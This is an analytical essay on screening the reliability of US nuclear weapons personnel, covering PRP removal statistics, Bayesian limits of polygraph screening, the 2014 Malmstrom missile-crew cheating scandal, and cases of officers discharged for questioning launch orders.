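Bangor and Fort Detrick show that screening can fail, but a handful of cases can't show how often. Estimating that would require knowing how many unsound people a program catches, how many it misses, and how many sound people it removes by mistake. For the PRP, the public record seems to contain only the total number of removals, and only up to 1990.

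### Decertifications from 1975 to 1990

Abrams took the totals from the Defense Department's annual reports. The table gives the first and last years of his series and three years in between, including those with the highest rate (1978) and the lowest (1986).

| Year | People in the PRP | Decertified | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
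| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Over these 16 years, commanders decertified about 66,000 people. Drug abuse was the largest cause, at 30%. Mental, physical or character traits accounted for 20%, courts-martial and other trouble with the law for 16%, poor attitude for 15%, alcohol for 11% and negligence for 8%.

The removal rate fell by almost half between 1983 and 1986. Abrams considered whether monitoring had become lax, found no evidence that it had, and attributed most of the fall to drug testing and the tougher drug policy of 1981. Removals for drugs dropped while removals for alcohol rose. In the late 1980s the department also began to let commanders remove people for aberrant behavior without a medical opinion, which would tend to push the rate up. A change in the rate can therefore result from a new rule or test as easily as from a change in the crews.

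Abrams calculated from the figures for 1975 to 1984 that, at a few percent a year, about 18% of people would lose their certification over four years in the program. All of them would have passed the initial screening, though many were probably sound at the time. He quotes a 1963 article by Christy and Rasmussen, who wrote that the navy's most dangerous situations had involved people with "no sign of psychiatric disturbance" when they first took on sensitive duties.

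The Department of Defense still required an annual status report on the program in 1993, but no later count of decertifications appears to be public. At the end of 2016 the PRP covered 10,603 people, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), and another 36,464 Air Force security personnel came under the separate Arming and Use of Force program. Because the Air Force had moved its guards out of the PRP, the PRP total is a poor measure of how many people worked with the weapons.

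In an earlier Energy Department program, doubts about a person's loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability generally accounted for less than 5% of removals each year from 1992 to 2000, according to the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education's *Personnel Security Assurance Program* (2001). Most of the other people removed had retired, had late paperwork or held jobs that the department had reclassified. The 5% is a share of removals, so it can't be compared with the PRP rates in the table, which are shares of everyone in the PRP.

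### The people missing from the count

A count of removals includes both people who were unfit for the work and people who were removed by mistake. It leaves out unfit people whom the program missed.

Suppose 2,000 of the 66,510 people in the program in 1990 were unsound, and commanders removed 1,800 of them along with 100 sound people. They would have missed 200 unsound people. If instead 10,000 were unsound, and commanders removed 1,700 of them along with 200 sound people, they would have missed 8,300. The annual report would show 1,900 removals in either case.

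Evidence about drug use suggests that the program missed many people. Abrams describes an Army nuclear missile battalion in which congressional investigators identified four marijuana dealers. A husband and wife who ran the business said that 125 others in the unit used the drug. Of these, 23 were in the PRP, and they stayed in it because the Army lacked hard evidence against them.

A rough calculation also suggests that the PRP missed many drug users. From 1975 to 1984 it removed about 1.5% of its people each year for drug abuse. In the 1980 survey of the whole military, 27% had used drugs in the previous month. Even if people in the PRP used drugs at a tenth of that rate, 2.7% would have used them in a single month, nearly twice the share the program removed in a year.

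The 1990 figures alone don't show how many unsound people were serving in the nuclear forces on a given day. That number depends on how long they served while unsound. Abrams wrote that the figures indicated "at least 1,900 unstable individuals" in the forces at any one time, but 1,900 is the number of people removed over the whole year. If each was unsound for six months before removal, about 950 would have been present at once, and if for two years, about 3,800.

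The label "unstable" is also too broad. Psychiatric or behavioral problems accounted for 27% of removals in 1990, or roughly 500 people. Others lost their certification for reasons such as negligence or a poor attitude, and some of them were presumably stable. But his figure omits unstable people the program never caught, so the true number could have been well below 1,900 or far above it. His broader claim that many unreliable people remained in the force is easier to defend, and the evidence from the missile battalion supports it.

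### What the lack of an unauthorized launch proves

There is no known case of an unauthorized nuclear launch, but coded locks, the two-person rule and launch procedures were in place alongside vetting, so it is unclear how much vetting contributed.

Suppose that these other safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts, and that over some period there would be 10 attempts with vetting and 30 without it. The chance of no launch during that period would be 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, with vetting and 0.99³⁰, or 74%, without it. Vetting would have prevented two-thirds of the attempts, but there would probably be no launch either way. A record without launches is therefore only weak evidence that vetting works.

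The number of attempts would be better evidence, but the public might not hear about them. The Pentagon took four years to confirm the sergeant's 1958 suicide threat. The Cold War record of American missile submarines is somewhat better evidence of their crews' reliability, because the submarines had no coded locks. But a launch still took several people, so the record can't show that each of them was reliable.

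### Bayes's rule and the polygraph

If a test's error rates are known, Bayes's rule gives the chance that a person it flags is really unsound. The rule needs three numbers. The base rate, *b*, is the share of the group that is unsound before anyone takes the test. The sensitivity, *s*, is the share of unsound people whom the test flags. The false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of sound people whom it flags. Then:

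$$P(\text{unsound} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{s \times b}{s \times b + f \times (1-b)}$$

The share of flagged people who are unsound is the number of people who are both unsound and flagged, divided by the total number flagged. When unsound people are rare, sound people can far outnumber them among those flagged, even if the test is rarely wrong about any one person.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applies this reasoning to a hypothetical agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. Examiners can set the threshold at which a suspicious reading counts as a fail. The table shows the results for a low threshold, which catches most of the spies, and a high threshold, which clears most of the loyal employees.

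| | Low bar | High bar |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 5% |

With the low bar, investigators would have to find 8 spies among the 1,606 people who failed. With the high bar, they would have only 41 people to investigate, but most of the spies would have passed. In his 2002 statement *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, the committee's chair, Stephen Fienberg, called both outcomes unacceptable and the polygraph a "blunt instrument".

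A single accuracy figure can hide all this. The high bar gives the right result for more than 99.5% of employees, but passing everyone without testing them would give the right result for 99.9%, because 9,990 of the 10,000 are loyal.

Real polygraph screening probably performs worse than the example. The National Research Council deliberately assumed a more accurate test than the research supports, and assumed that no spy would try to beat the test. Its committee estimated accuracy from 57 studies of specific incidents, usually mock crimes. Someone who has "stolen" an object in a laboratory knows exactly what the examiner is asking about, whereas an employee asked whether they have ever revealed classified information may not know whether some old conversation counts.

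The errors may also affect some people more than others. The committee cites evidence that truthful people can react in ways that look like deception if they belong to a stigmatized group or if others believe they are guilty.

The committee saw some use for the polygraph because fear of the test may deter people from breaking rules or prompt them to confess. But this works only as long as they believe in the test, and officials who believe in it may neglect other checks. The committee advised agencies that keep the polygraph to treat a failed test as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee. Doctors use imperfect screening tests in much the same way, but they usually have a more accurate test to confirm the result, which doesn't exist for spying.

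### A crew of ten

Consider ten people who operate a critical system and take a test with the low bar from the committee's example. It flags 80% of disloyal people and 16% of loyal ones. Assume that 1% of the people who might fill these posts are disloyal, ten times the share in the imaginary agency. For someone who fails, Bayes's rule gives:

$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.01}{0.80 \times 0.01 + 0.16 \times 0.99} = \frac{0.0080}{0.1664} \approx 4.8\%$$

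The odds are about 20 to 1 that the person is loyal. If all ten crew members are loyal and each independently has a 16% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or 82.5%. The chance that two or more fail is about 49%. A commander who removed everyone who failed would therefore have about an even chance of losing at least a fifth of a loyal crew.

Repeating the test helps only if its errors are independent. If they are, a second failure would raise the chance of disloyalty from 5% to 20%, and a third would raise it to 56%. But someone who reacts strongly to the examiner's questions will probably do so again next time. A different kind of evidence, such as unexplained payments into a bank account, would be more informative than another test on the same machine. Even with independent errors, a loyal operator tested annually would have a 58% chance of falsely failing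 at least once in five years.

When a problem is more common, a larger share of the people a test flags actually have it. Abrams reports that the 1980 survey found alcohol dependence in 7% of military personnel. At that base rate, about 27% of the people flagged by a test with the same error rates would be alcohol dependent. A doctor could confirm or rule out the problem in each of them within weeks, while an investigation into someone's allegiance can go on for years without reaching a conclusion. This is a practical reason to keep reliability screening separate from loyalty screening. Evidence that justifies a medical examination may fall far short of what is needed to accuse someone of treason.

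### When replacements are scarce

After a bad test result, an official must decide whether to remove the person. Let *p* be the chance that the person is unsound, *H* the expected harm if an unsound person stays, and *C* the harm from losing that person's work. Removal makes sense when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, which means *p* is greater than *C/H*.

In a large unit with trained spares, *C* is small. If *C* is 1 and *H* is 100, the official should remove anyone with more than a 1% chance of being unsound. That includes the operator who failed the test above, whose chance is 4.8%. In a crew of ten with no spares, *C* might be 10, which raises the threshold to 10%. The same operator would then stay, although the evidence and the danger are the same.

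A higher threshold for removing someone can be reasonable, since an understaffed crew is dangerous too. But a commander has to deal with an empty post every day, while the harm from an unsound person may never occur and would mostly fall on others if it did. Commanders are therefore likely to set the threshold higher than the country would want.

Abrams gives two examples. At an Army nuclear missile site, a subordinate asked the company commander for a drug detection program. The commander ignored the request for three months because he knew he was unlikely to get replacements for anyone he lost from the PRP. He acted only after some of his soldiers were arrested for possession. In 1969 an Air Force major kept three men on nuclear security work after learning that they had dangerous psychiatric problems. One of them allegedly lost control while holding a loaded carbine. The major testified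 that he had kept the men because he was understaffed.

Neither officer had to request a formal waiver, which would have left a record for a superior to question. Commanders also had little reason to remove drug users because of how the military measured readiness. According to Abrams, the Defense Department judged whether a unit was ready for combat by counting its people and equipment, without considering their quality. A unit with drug users could count as ready, but removing them left vacancies that reduced the count.

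Scarcity also affects entry screening. In the late 1960s the submarine service had so few applicants and lost so many people that it accepted between 80% and 95% of candidates. A service that has to accept 95% of applicants can't reject everyone flagged by a test that flags 16% of the sound ones. It has to ignore most of the flags or raise the threshold until the test flags almost nobody.

Commanders can also cause shortages by being too strict. *Defense Science Board*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes one of the board's reports on the Air Force's version of the PRP. According to the report, the Air Force temporarily decertified people over even potentially disqualifying information, until someone established that they were still reliable. It automatically suspended people when its own doctors referred them for certain medical care off base. The panel thought this had created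 an atmosphere of distrust. Suspending people before checking whether they are still reliable produces false positives, and the rest of the crew has to cover the missing shifts.

In the Defense Science Board's *Air Force Nuclear Enterprise Follow-on Review*, the panel's chairman complained that the Air Force was avoiding "very small technical risk" while accepting much greater risk to the staffing of essential nuclear work. Mass suspensions create the same staffing risk on a larger scale, as they did at the Malmstrom missile base in Montana in 2014.

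### Oppenheimer's clearance

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the Second World War, is the best-known American example of a scarce specialist whose background raised security doubts. Army security officers distrusted him because his wife, his brother and several of his friends had been Communists. In July 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic bomb project, ordered them to clear Oppenheimer anyway because he considered him essential.

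In June 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission voted four to one against restoring J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance, and he never regained it. By then he was only an occasional consultant, and the weapons laboratories employed many other physicists, so the government lost much less by excluding him than it would have in 1943, when he directed Los Alamos.

Scarcity explains only part of the reversal. Oppenheimer had made powerful enemies, partly by opposing a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, and the hearing took place at the height of the anti-Communist campaigns of the early 1950s. He had also lied to security officers in 1943 about a friend who had sounded him out on passing information to the Soviet Union. But officials had known about that for years, and the commission had renewed his clearance in 1947.

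In 1954, the board that heard Oppenheimer's case described him as loyal but recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring his clearance. The US Energy Secretary vacated the 1954 decision in 2022 because the process was flawed. Vetting had also worked badly in 1943, when officials overrode security officers' doubts about him because they needed him. By 1954 he was easier to replace, and officials who disliked his advice could use the old doubts against him.

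### Making it cheaper to remove someone

The most direct remedy is to train more people than the system needs. If a test wrongly flags 16% of sound people, a crew of exactly ten will usually be short after the first round. With 14 trained people, the chance that at least ten pass is about 94%. A commander with spares can suspend someone while a doubtful result is investigated, without leaving the crew short.

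Reserves also add risk, because each extra person who knows the system is another potential insider threat. If 1% of candidates are disloyal, the chance of having at least one disloyal person rises from about 10% in a group of 10 to about 13% in a group of 14. Training reserves on a simulator and withholding real access until they are needed would reduce this risk.

Abrams suggested higher status, more pay and better benefits for unpopular posts, so that the services would have more applicants to choose from. He also wanted outside professionals, especially psychiatrists, to monitor people in the program, because commanders work under the same stresses as the people they judge. Another argument for outsiders is that they don't have to fill the empty post.

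Another remedy is to reduce the number of people who need access. The Energy Department cut its polygraph program from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006 and 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. At a false-positive rate of 16%, this would reduce the number of loyal employees who fail from about 3,200 to at most 400. A failed test would still be no stronger evidence that someone was a spy, unless spies were more common in the smaller group. Narrower access also gives each remaining person more power, and losing one member of a very small crew may stop the work.

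Officials can also make removal less harmful to the person. The National Research Council warned that agencies may lose skilled people who are falsely suspected, or who leave because they fear they will be. If someone under suspicion can move to other work at the same rank and pay while investigators check the facts, a mistake does less damage and the commander has less reason to ignore warning signs. The armed forces can often arrange this, since a technician who maintains nuclear bombers can usually maintain other aircraft. It is harder for people whose skills have few other uses within the government, which may include some AI specialists. Their employer would have to create suitable work in advance, such as training the reserves or testing systems that are not yet in use.

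## How vetted missile crews hid misconduct together

In January 2014 the Air Force removed dozens of missile officers from duty at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana for cheating on their nuclear proficiency tests. They were all PRP-certified and required to report misconduct by colleagues. The cheating had gone on for two years, and apparently nobody had reported it.

The base's 341st Missile Wing was responsible for 150 of the country's 450 Minuteman III missiles. It ran 15 underground launch control centers, each with a crew of two on a 24-hour shift. Between 190 and 200 officers shared this work, most of them lieutenants and captains in their twenties.

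### Answers by text message

Each crew member took three written tests a month, each with about 30 questions and a pass mark of 90%, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014). The questions covered launch codes, missile operations and "emergency war orders", the messages used to target and launch the missiles.

Officers texted each other the answers, sometimes as photographs. Investigators nicknamed four of them "the librarians" because most of the exchanges ran through them, Burns (2014) reported in *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring*. Ten officers sent or received a classified answer without any safeguards, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force seeks less perfection in its nuclear missile corps*. The wing passed an inspection in October 2013, while the answers were still circulating. Its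 commander, Colonel Robert Stanley, said his people were leaving the inspection with "a perfect score", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

Investigators discovered the cheating by accident. In August 2013 the Air Force Office of Special Investigations (OSI) was looking into drug use by two young officers in California. Their phones held messages to or from 11 officers at other bases, some at Malmstrom. When agents searched the Malmstrom officers' phones, they found test answers. Investigators later admitted that the cheating might not have come out without the drug case, according to Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*.

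On January 15, 2014, the Air Force announced that it had withdrawn the nuclear certifications of 34 officers and suspended their security clearances. Every missile crew in the country had to take a new test by the end of the next day, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014). Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear missiles and bombers, then ordered a commander-directed investigation, an inquiry that a commander opens into his own organization. He chose Lieutenant General James Holmes of the Air Force's training command to lead it. Holmes's team visited all three missile wings and the school that trains their crews, and finished within a month.

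### How many took part

Officials gave several totals over the next ten weeks as the inquiry grew.

| Date in 2014 | Officers implicated | What was known |
|---|---|---|
| January 15 | 34 | One sender, 16 recipients, and others who probably knew |
| Late January | 92 | All suspected of cheating or of knowing about it |
| February 26 | 98 | 79 cases substantiated, 9 unsubstantiated, 10 kept by OSI |
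| March 27 | 100 | 82 cases substantiated, 9 unsubstantiated, 9 still with OSI |

*9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns* (Harper, 2014) gives the final breakdown. The simplest explanation for the rise from 79 to 82 is that investigators added two officers after Holmes finished and OSI handed over one of its ten cases. On these figures, just over 40% of Malmstrom's launch officers had cheated, tried to cheat or kept quiet about it. If the allegations in all nine open cases were true, the share was close to half.

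The Air Force removed nine of the wing's commanders and senior staff, almost the entire operational chain of command. None had taken part, but Wilson said they should have known what their crews were doing. Stanley, whom the Air Force had nominated for promotion to brigadier general days before the scandal broke, resigned.

Most of the crew members received light punishments. Lowther (2015), in *A year later*, counted 16 who had lost pay and received a reprimand. Most of the others received written warnings or similar paperwork, and four cases were still open. Punishments in the drug cases were more severe. By August 2015 the Air Force had dismissed three Malmstrom officers (Tabish, 2015, *Third Officer Dismissed from Air Force in Drug Case*). One launch officer admitted taking ecstasy five times between January 2013 and February 2014 (Air Force Times, 2015, *Malmstrom officer found guilty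 of drug use*), a period that ended after the announcement of the cheating scandal.

### Covering the empty seats

Fifteen control centers with two seats each need 30 officers a day, or 900 shifts in a 30-day month. If 200 officers share the shifts equally, each works four or five. With half of the officers gone, each of the others would have had to work nine.

Wilson avoided this by borrowing crews from the other two missile wings, at Minot in North Dakota and F.E. Warren in Wyoming. He also sent Malmstrom most of the new graduates from the missile school at Vandenberg in California. In March he expected the wing to be back at full strength within three months, and he said its work had continued without interruption.

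The Air Force could suspend so many people because it had two other bases whose crews operated the same missile. But the replacements came from the same small community, and investigators had not searched their phones.

### Why they cheated

Wilson and Lowther say that none of the officers needed help to pass. This is hard to check because cheating had distorted the scores, but the promotion system gave even good students a reason to cheat.

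A crew that does everything right has little to show for it. In *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force* (2016), Fujii-Takamoto, an Air Force officer, draws on Holmes's findings to explain that supervisors could tell crew members apart only by their mistakes. Someone who got three of 30 questions wrong passed but fell behind colleagues with perfect scores in the competition for instructor posts and office jobs, which led to promotion and took officers off underground duty.

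Commanders wanted high scores too, because they saw them as a sign that their units were ready for outside inspections. Holmes concluded that leaders pressed for high scores while "tacitly condoning" crew commanders and test supervisors who helped junior officers. The Observer-Reporter's *Air Force nuclear test cheating related to flawed leadership* reports that 60.2% of respondents to Holmes's survey agreed at least to some extent that their squadron's leaders knew about improper behavior. 10.4% declined to answer. One crew member called the squadron's leaders "just another generation of cheaters".

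These answers show what the crews believed, and the crews gave them after the scandal had broken, when blaming superiors was convenient. Holmes found that no commander had known about the specific cheating at Malmstrom. Still, three-quarters of the accused were lieutenants, and Tony Carr, a retired Air Force officer, argued that they had probably adopted standards they found when they arrived. Holmes's team also found that instructors at Vandenberg had "conditioned" some trainees to expect help on tests at their first base.

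The squadrons also had few mid-ranking officers between the young crews and a lieutenant colonel who was busy with administration. Fujii-Takamoto reports that crew members became loyal to each other rather than to their leaders or the organization. They worked in pairs underground but took the tests alone, and sharing answers could look like teamwork.

Wilson put more weight on the four officers at the center. He told reporters that three of them were also involved in drugs, and that without the four the cheating would probably never have happened. Fujii-Takamoto's summary of the investigation links only one of them to drugs and three to sharing classified material. Whichever account is right, other officers also sent answers. Of the 79 officers in Holmes's substantiated cases, 32 had sent answers, and at least 31 of those were not among the four, because OSI had kept three of the four's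 cases. Removing the four might have slowed the exchange, but many others were willing to keep it going.

### Why nobody reported it

Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said things could have been very different if one person had spoken up. In his resignation letter, Stanley complained that not "one solitary airman" had done so. Both treated the silence as dozens of individual failures of integrity.

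Suppose that each of the 79 officers had a 5% chance of reporting the cheating at some point in the two years, and that each decided independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them would do it is:

$$1 - 0.95^{79} \approx 98\%$$

If the 79 officers had decided independently whether to report, the chance that all of them stayed silent would have reached 50% only if each had less than a 0.9% chance of reporting. More plausibly, they all had the same reasons to keep quiet. The calculation overstates how surprising the silence was, because a ring that someone reports early never grows to 79 people and becomes a scandal.

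Most of the 79 would also have had to incriminate themselves. In January, officials thought about half of the first 34 suspects only knew about the cheating, but the later figures in Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* are very different.

| What the officer did | Number |
|---|---|
| Sent and received answers | 28 |
| Only sent answers | 4 |
| Asked for answers and got them | 9 |
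| Received answers | 30 |
| Asked for answers but got none | 3 |
| Knew and said nothing | 5 |

Only five of the 79 could have reported the others without admitting to cheating or trying to cheat. If each of the five had an independent 5% chance of reporting them, the chance that at least one would is 23%.

Adding more colleagues does little to expose misconduct when they all have the same motives. If nobody in half of all units ever reports anyone, and each person in the other half has a 10% chance of doing so, the average is still 5%. But a ring of 79 people now has only about a 50% chance of exposure, and so does a ring of 158, because the extra people in a silent unit don't report anyone either.

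Malmstrom's officers competed under the same promotion rules and depended on each other during long shifts. Most of those surveyed also thought their leaders already knew about the cheating, so reporting it to a squadron commander could seem risky and pointless.

Shared motives also weaken the two-person rule, because a second person is a useful witness only if willing to contradict the first, who may be the senior officer. In May 2013, a maintenance team entered a Malmstrom control center while one of the two crew members was asleep. The crew's commander ordered the deputy to lie about it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

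Wilson nevertheless relied on self-reporting as evidence that nobody had cheated at the other two wings. He had asked every missile crew member, as part of their PRP duties, whether they knew of any cheating, and nobody outside Malmstrom said yes. But the same duty had produced no reports at Malmstrom for two years. Reporters at the briefing asked whether investigators had also examined phones at the other bases. Wilson answered that they had followed the evidence, and it had not led there. Air Force documents had contained hints of a cheating problem at Minot many months earlier, according to The Washington Times (2014), and Holmes's surveys found similar attitudes to testing at all three bases. The evidence that nobody cheated at Minot or F.E. Warren is therefore weak, though none of this proves that anyone did.

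The number of people removed from the PRP did not reveal the misconduct either. The Center for Public Integrity reports that the three services decertified about 310 people in 2007, or 1.83% of those covered, and that the Air Force removed fewer than 30 officers from critical posts in its bomber and missile forces in 2013, four of them because of drugs. By March 2014, the Air Force had substantiated 82 cases of misconduct among launch officers at a single base.

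### The drug ring at F.E. Warren

Two years later, a group of airmen who guarded nuclear missiles at F.E. Warren also hid for months that they were buying, selling and taking LSD and other illegal drugs. The Associated Press reported this from transcripts it obtained of seven court-martial proceedings (Los Angeles Times, 2018). The Air Force disciplined 14 of the airmen, and courts-martial convicted six of using or distributing LSD.

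At a gathering in late 2015, Airman Nickolos Harris, the group's alleged leader, set out rules for taking LSD. The first was "No social media at all." In March 2016 one member broke it by posting a Snapchat video of himself smoking marijuana, which led investigators to the group. Another airman became an informant only after the investigation had begun.

Drug tests were little help, because the Pentagon had dropped LSD from its standard tests in December 2006 after very few people tested positive. A month before the investigation became public, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work visited the base to check on progress in fixing the missile force and heard of nothing wrong.

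The silence at F.E. Warren is less surprising statistically. If each of the 14 people had an independent 5% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would be only 51%. The motives also differed, since no one had to use LSD to be promoted and there is no sign that commanders tolerated it. But each member who took or sold drugs had his own crime to hide, just as most of the Malmstrom officers had themselves cheated. Harris received 12 months in jail, and an airman who had fled to Mexico received 13.

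The Air Force said that the drug use took place off duty and that it had several checks to keep impaired people from working. Nobody accused the airmen of taking drugs on duty, but it is unclear how soon after taking LSD they went back to work.

### What the Air Force changed

After Malmstrom, the Air Force first tried to remove the reason to cheat. It stopped recording scores on the monthly tests and marked them only pass or fail. Later it replaced the tests with an extra monthly session in a launch simulator, where crews could make mistakes without losing their place on duty. In January, James had rejected the narrower remedy of putting more supervisors in the classrooms. She said the Air Force could do that if cheating were the only concern, Garamone reported in *Air Force addresses aspects of cheating scandal*.

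Wilson's staff also considered rewards for missile duty, such as badges and extra pay. According to Lowther, the Air Force shifted $160 million to the missile force and funded 1,102 more posts in the nuclear command, over 700 of them for the missile wings and their headquarters. Each missile squadron got two assistant operations officers to help bridge the gap between the crews and their commander. Under a new career plan, officers would spend three years on crews and then three as instructors or evaluators.

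It is less clear what changed for someone who wanted to report a colleague. Neither Wilson's briefing nor Lowther's review mentions a new anonymous channel, though one of the more than 300 recommendations from the Air Force's improvement program may have covered it. Such a channel would let people bypass a commander they distrusted, but it would protect them less in a very small crew, where the accused could easily guess who had made the report.

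Lowther found a "stark contrast" when he returned to the three wings after a year, and wrote that 98% of the program's recommendations were complete or under way. But he had served on Holmes's team, so he was not an independent judge, and he measured how much the Air Force had done rather than whether crews had become more honest. He thought the long-term effects were uncertain, and some experienced officers told him they feared a new commander would move the money and people elsewhere.

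Changing the tests probably reduced cheating, since perfect scores were no longer recorded and nobody needed to cheat to get one. But it may not have made crews more willing to report each other. The drug ring at F.E. Warren, active by late 2015, suggests that at least some airmen in the missile force did not become more willing.

Removals of senior officers are even harder to interpret. By November 2014 the Air Force had fired or disciplined at least 16 nuclear missile commanders and other senior officers in a year and a half, according to the Observer-Reporter's *Discipline against nuke officers topped 16*. That could reflect worse conduct or stricter superiors. In November 2024, after an investigation, the commander at Malmstrom removed Colonel Jeremy Russell, who led the group that maintains the wing's missiles. Task & Purpose reported that officials would not discuss the investigation's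 findings or say whether it concerned the nuclear mission.

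## Screening for reliability and screening for political loyalty

The Malmstrom officers who shared test answers were dishonest, but nobody accused them of disloyalty to the United States. Screening them only for allegiance would have revealed little wrong with them.

Officials who screen for reliability look at health and conduct, including medical records, debts, arrests, test scores and behavior on shift. They turn away people who are ill, careless, dishonest or poorly trained to prevent accidents, theft and the use of weapons without orders. Officials who screen for loyalty look at what people say about the ruler or the state, which groups they have joined, who their friends are and who got them promoted. They turn away critics and people with ties to rivals because they fear leaks, defections, disobedience or a coup.

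A spy would fail both kinds of screening, but many other people would fail only one. The table shows how four of them might fare if a ruler did the loyalty screening.

| Person | Reliability screening | Loyalty screening for a ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Competent dissenter | Passes | Fails |
| Loyal alcoholic | Off duty until treated | Passes |
| Dependable officer who asks whether an order is lawful | Disputed | Fails |
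| Careerist who professes whatever the job requires | Usually passes | Passes |

Screening for political loyalty could remove a warhead technician who criticizes the government at dinner but follows every procedure at work. Removing her would not make an accident less likely, and may make one more likely if her replacement is less skilled.

American rules remove alcoholics from nuclear duty but allow them back after successful treatment. A ruler more concerned with loyalty might prefer to leave an alcoholic on duty untreated, because a man whose career depends on the ruler overlooking his drinking can't easily change sides. But a foreign agent could exploit the same weakness.

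The careerist is the hardest to catch because professing loyalty is easy. Suppose that 50 of 100 candidates sincerely support the ruler and all 50 say so. If nothing depends on the answer, perhaps five of the others also claim to support him, and 91% of those who profess loyalty mean it. If the job depends on the answer, perhaps 40 of the others claim to, and the share falls to 56%. That is little better than the 50% he would get without asking, and the ten candidates he has excluded are those who answered honestly that they did not support him.

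### Attitude and allegiance in the American criteria

The American criteria include allegiance to the United States and a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty, so they are not purely technical. The Department of Defense also lists "poor attitude or lack of motivation" as a warning sign of emotional, mental and personality disorders. A positive attitude toward PRP responsibilities can count in mitigation after a security violation, so an enthusiast may get more leniency than a skeptic for the same violation.

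Most of the people in Abrams's figures who lost their certification for poor attitude were probably bored or careless rather than morally troubled, but the totals don't separate the two groups.

There is a good argument for asking launch officers about their attitude toward nuclear weapons, because an officer who will not launch is no use as a deterrent, however sober and skilled. But no medical or technical fact settles how a person ought to feel about these weapons, so a commander who screens for attitude may be selecting people partly by their moral beliefs.

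Allegiance to the United States also differs from allegiance to its president. American officers swear to "support and defend the Constitution" and don't promise to obey any particular person. Enlisted personnel swear the same, and add that they will obey the president and their officers in accordance with regulations and military law. From August 1934, German soldiers swore unconditional obedience to Adolf Hitler by name.

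An oath to a constitution leaves open who decides what the constitution requires. American military law gives subordinates only a small part in that decision. They must obey lawful orders, and military courts generally presume that an order is lawful unless it is obviously criminal, such as an order to shoot prisoners. A soldier who sees the prisoners can apply this rule, but someone who receives a coded message in an underground control center has much less information for judging whether the order is criminal.

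### Harold Hering and John VanderMolen

In 1973 Major Harold Hering was training as a missile launch officer at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. He had served several tours in Vietnam, flying helicopters into combat zones to rescue the wounded, and he expected a promotion to lieutenant colonel. During the course he asked how he could know that an order to launch his missiles was lawful and came from a sane president.

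The Air Force took Hering off the course. He appealed for two years, but a board of inquiry recommended his discharge, and he became a truck driver. Ron Rosenbaum tells the story in *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (Slate, 2011), drawing on Hering's statements at the time and later correspondence with him. Rosenbaum dedicated a book to Hering and openly takes his side.

The Air Force officially answered that the information went beyond Hering's "need to know", the usual test for access to secrets. Hering replied that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". He also told the board that he did not want to disobey a lawful order. His oath allowed him to carry out only lawful orders, and he wanted to be sure he would be keeping it when he turned the key.

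The Air Force had already discharged another trainee, Lieutenant John VanderMolen, over doubts about launching. His case produced a fuller public record, the D.C. Circuit's *Vandermolen v. Stetson* (1977). The Air Force sent VanderMolen, a highly rated intelligence officer, to missile training in Illinois in March 1970. An instructor told the class that anyone with personal qualms about nuclear weapons should speak up at once, to avoid wasting the training. VanderMolen spoke up, having just learned that American strategy might include destroying large population centers and that launch officers would not know their targets.

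VanderMolen's instructors recorded that he objected to any use of nuclear weapons, but he maintained that he objected only to killing civilians. A faculty board removed him under the Human Reliability Program, which was then the Air Force's name for its nuclear screening and is unrelated to the Energy Department's program. The colonel in charge of missile training had told him that this would not jeopardize his career outside nuclear work.

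Within a year, the Air Force cancelled his promotion to captain and discharged him, in February 1971, because he had "expressed a doubt as to his ability to execute a missile launch order". One officer who gave him a low rating admitted never having observed his work.

In 1977 the appeals court ordered the Air Force to reinstate him with back pay. The judges objected that the faculty board had not given him a lawyer, a transcript or the chance to call witnesses. They didn't decide whether his doubts were a valid reason for discharge. They also held that the Air Force could not use the disqualification to justify cancelling his promotion, quoting the screening manual's statement that a disqualification was not in itself "cause for punitive measures".

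Judge Robb dissented, arguing that the armed forces cannot keep someone who picks which legal orders to follow, and that it made no difference which targets VanderMolen objected to. This is a strong argument against VanderMolen, who doubted he could carry out some orders even if they were legal. It is weaker against Hering, who was willing to obey legal orders and was asking how to recognize one.

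The better argument against Hering is that crews could not judge an order's legality well, because they have minutes to act and don't know the targets or the reason for the order. If they stopped to try, a justified retaliation might fail, and an enemy who expected them to hesitate might be more willing to attack. On this view, senior officials and lawyers should settle questions of legality when they approve the war plans.

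Hering had not asked to review the war plans himself, so the Air Force could have met much of his concern by describing the checks above him without revealing any targets. It may have had few checks to describe. Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that a president who wants to launch "doesn't have to check with anybody". A lawyer's approval of a plan also doesn't ensure that the president who later orders it is sane.

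These two cases may also have taught other trainees to keep quiet. A later case before the U.S. Claims Court (1989) concerned an officer whom the Air Force discharged in 1981. A lieutenant colonel had testified that concerns about using nuclear weapons were common among people in missile training. If so, removing those who speak up leaves many others with similar doubts in the force, and the Air Force does not know who they are.

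Decades later, Hering told Rosenbaum that he would ask the question again. He also wrote that perhaps he "was not a good match for duty as a missile launch officer".

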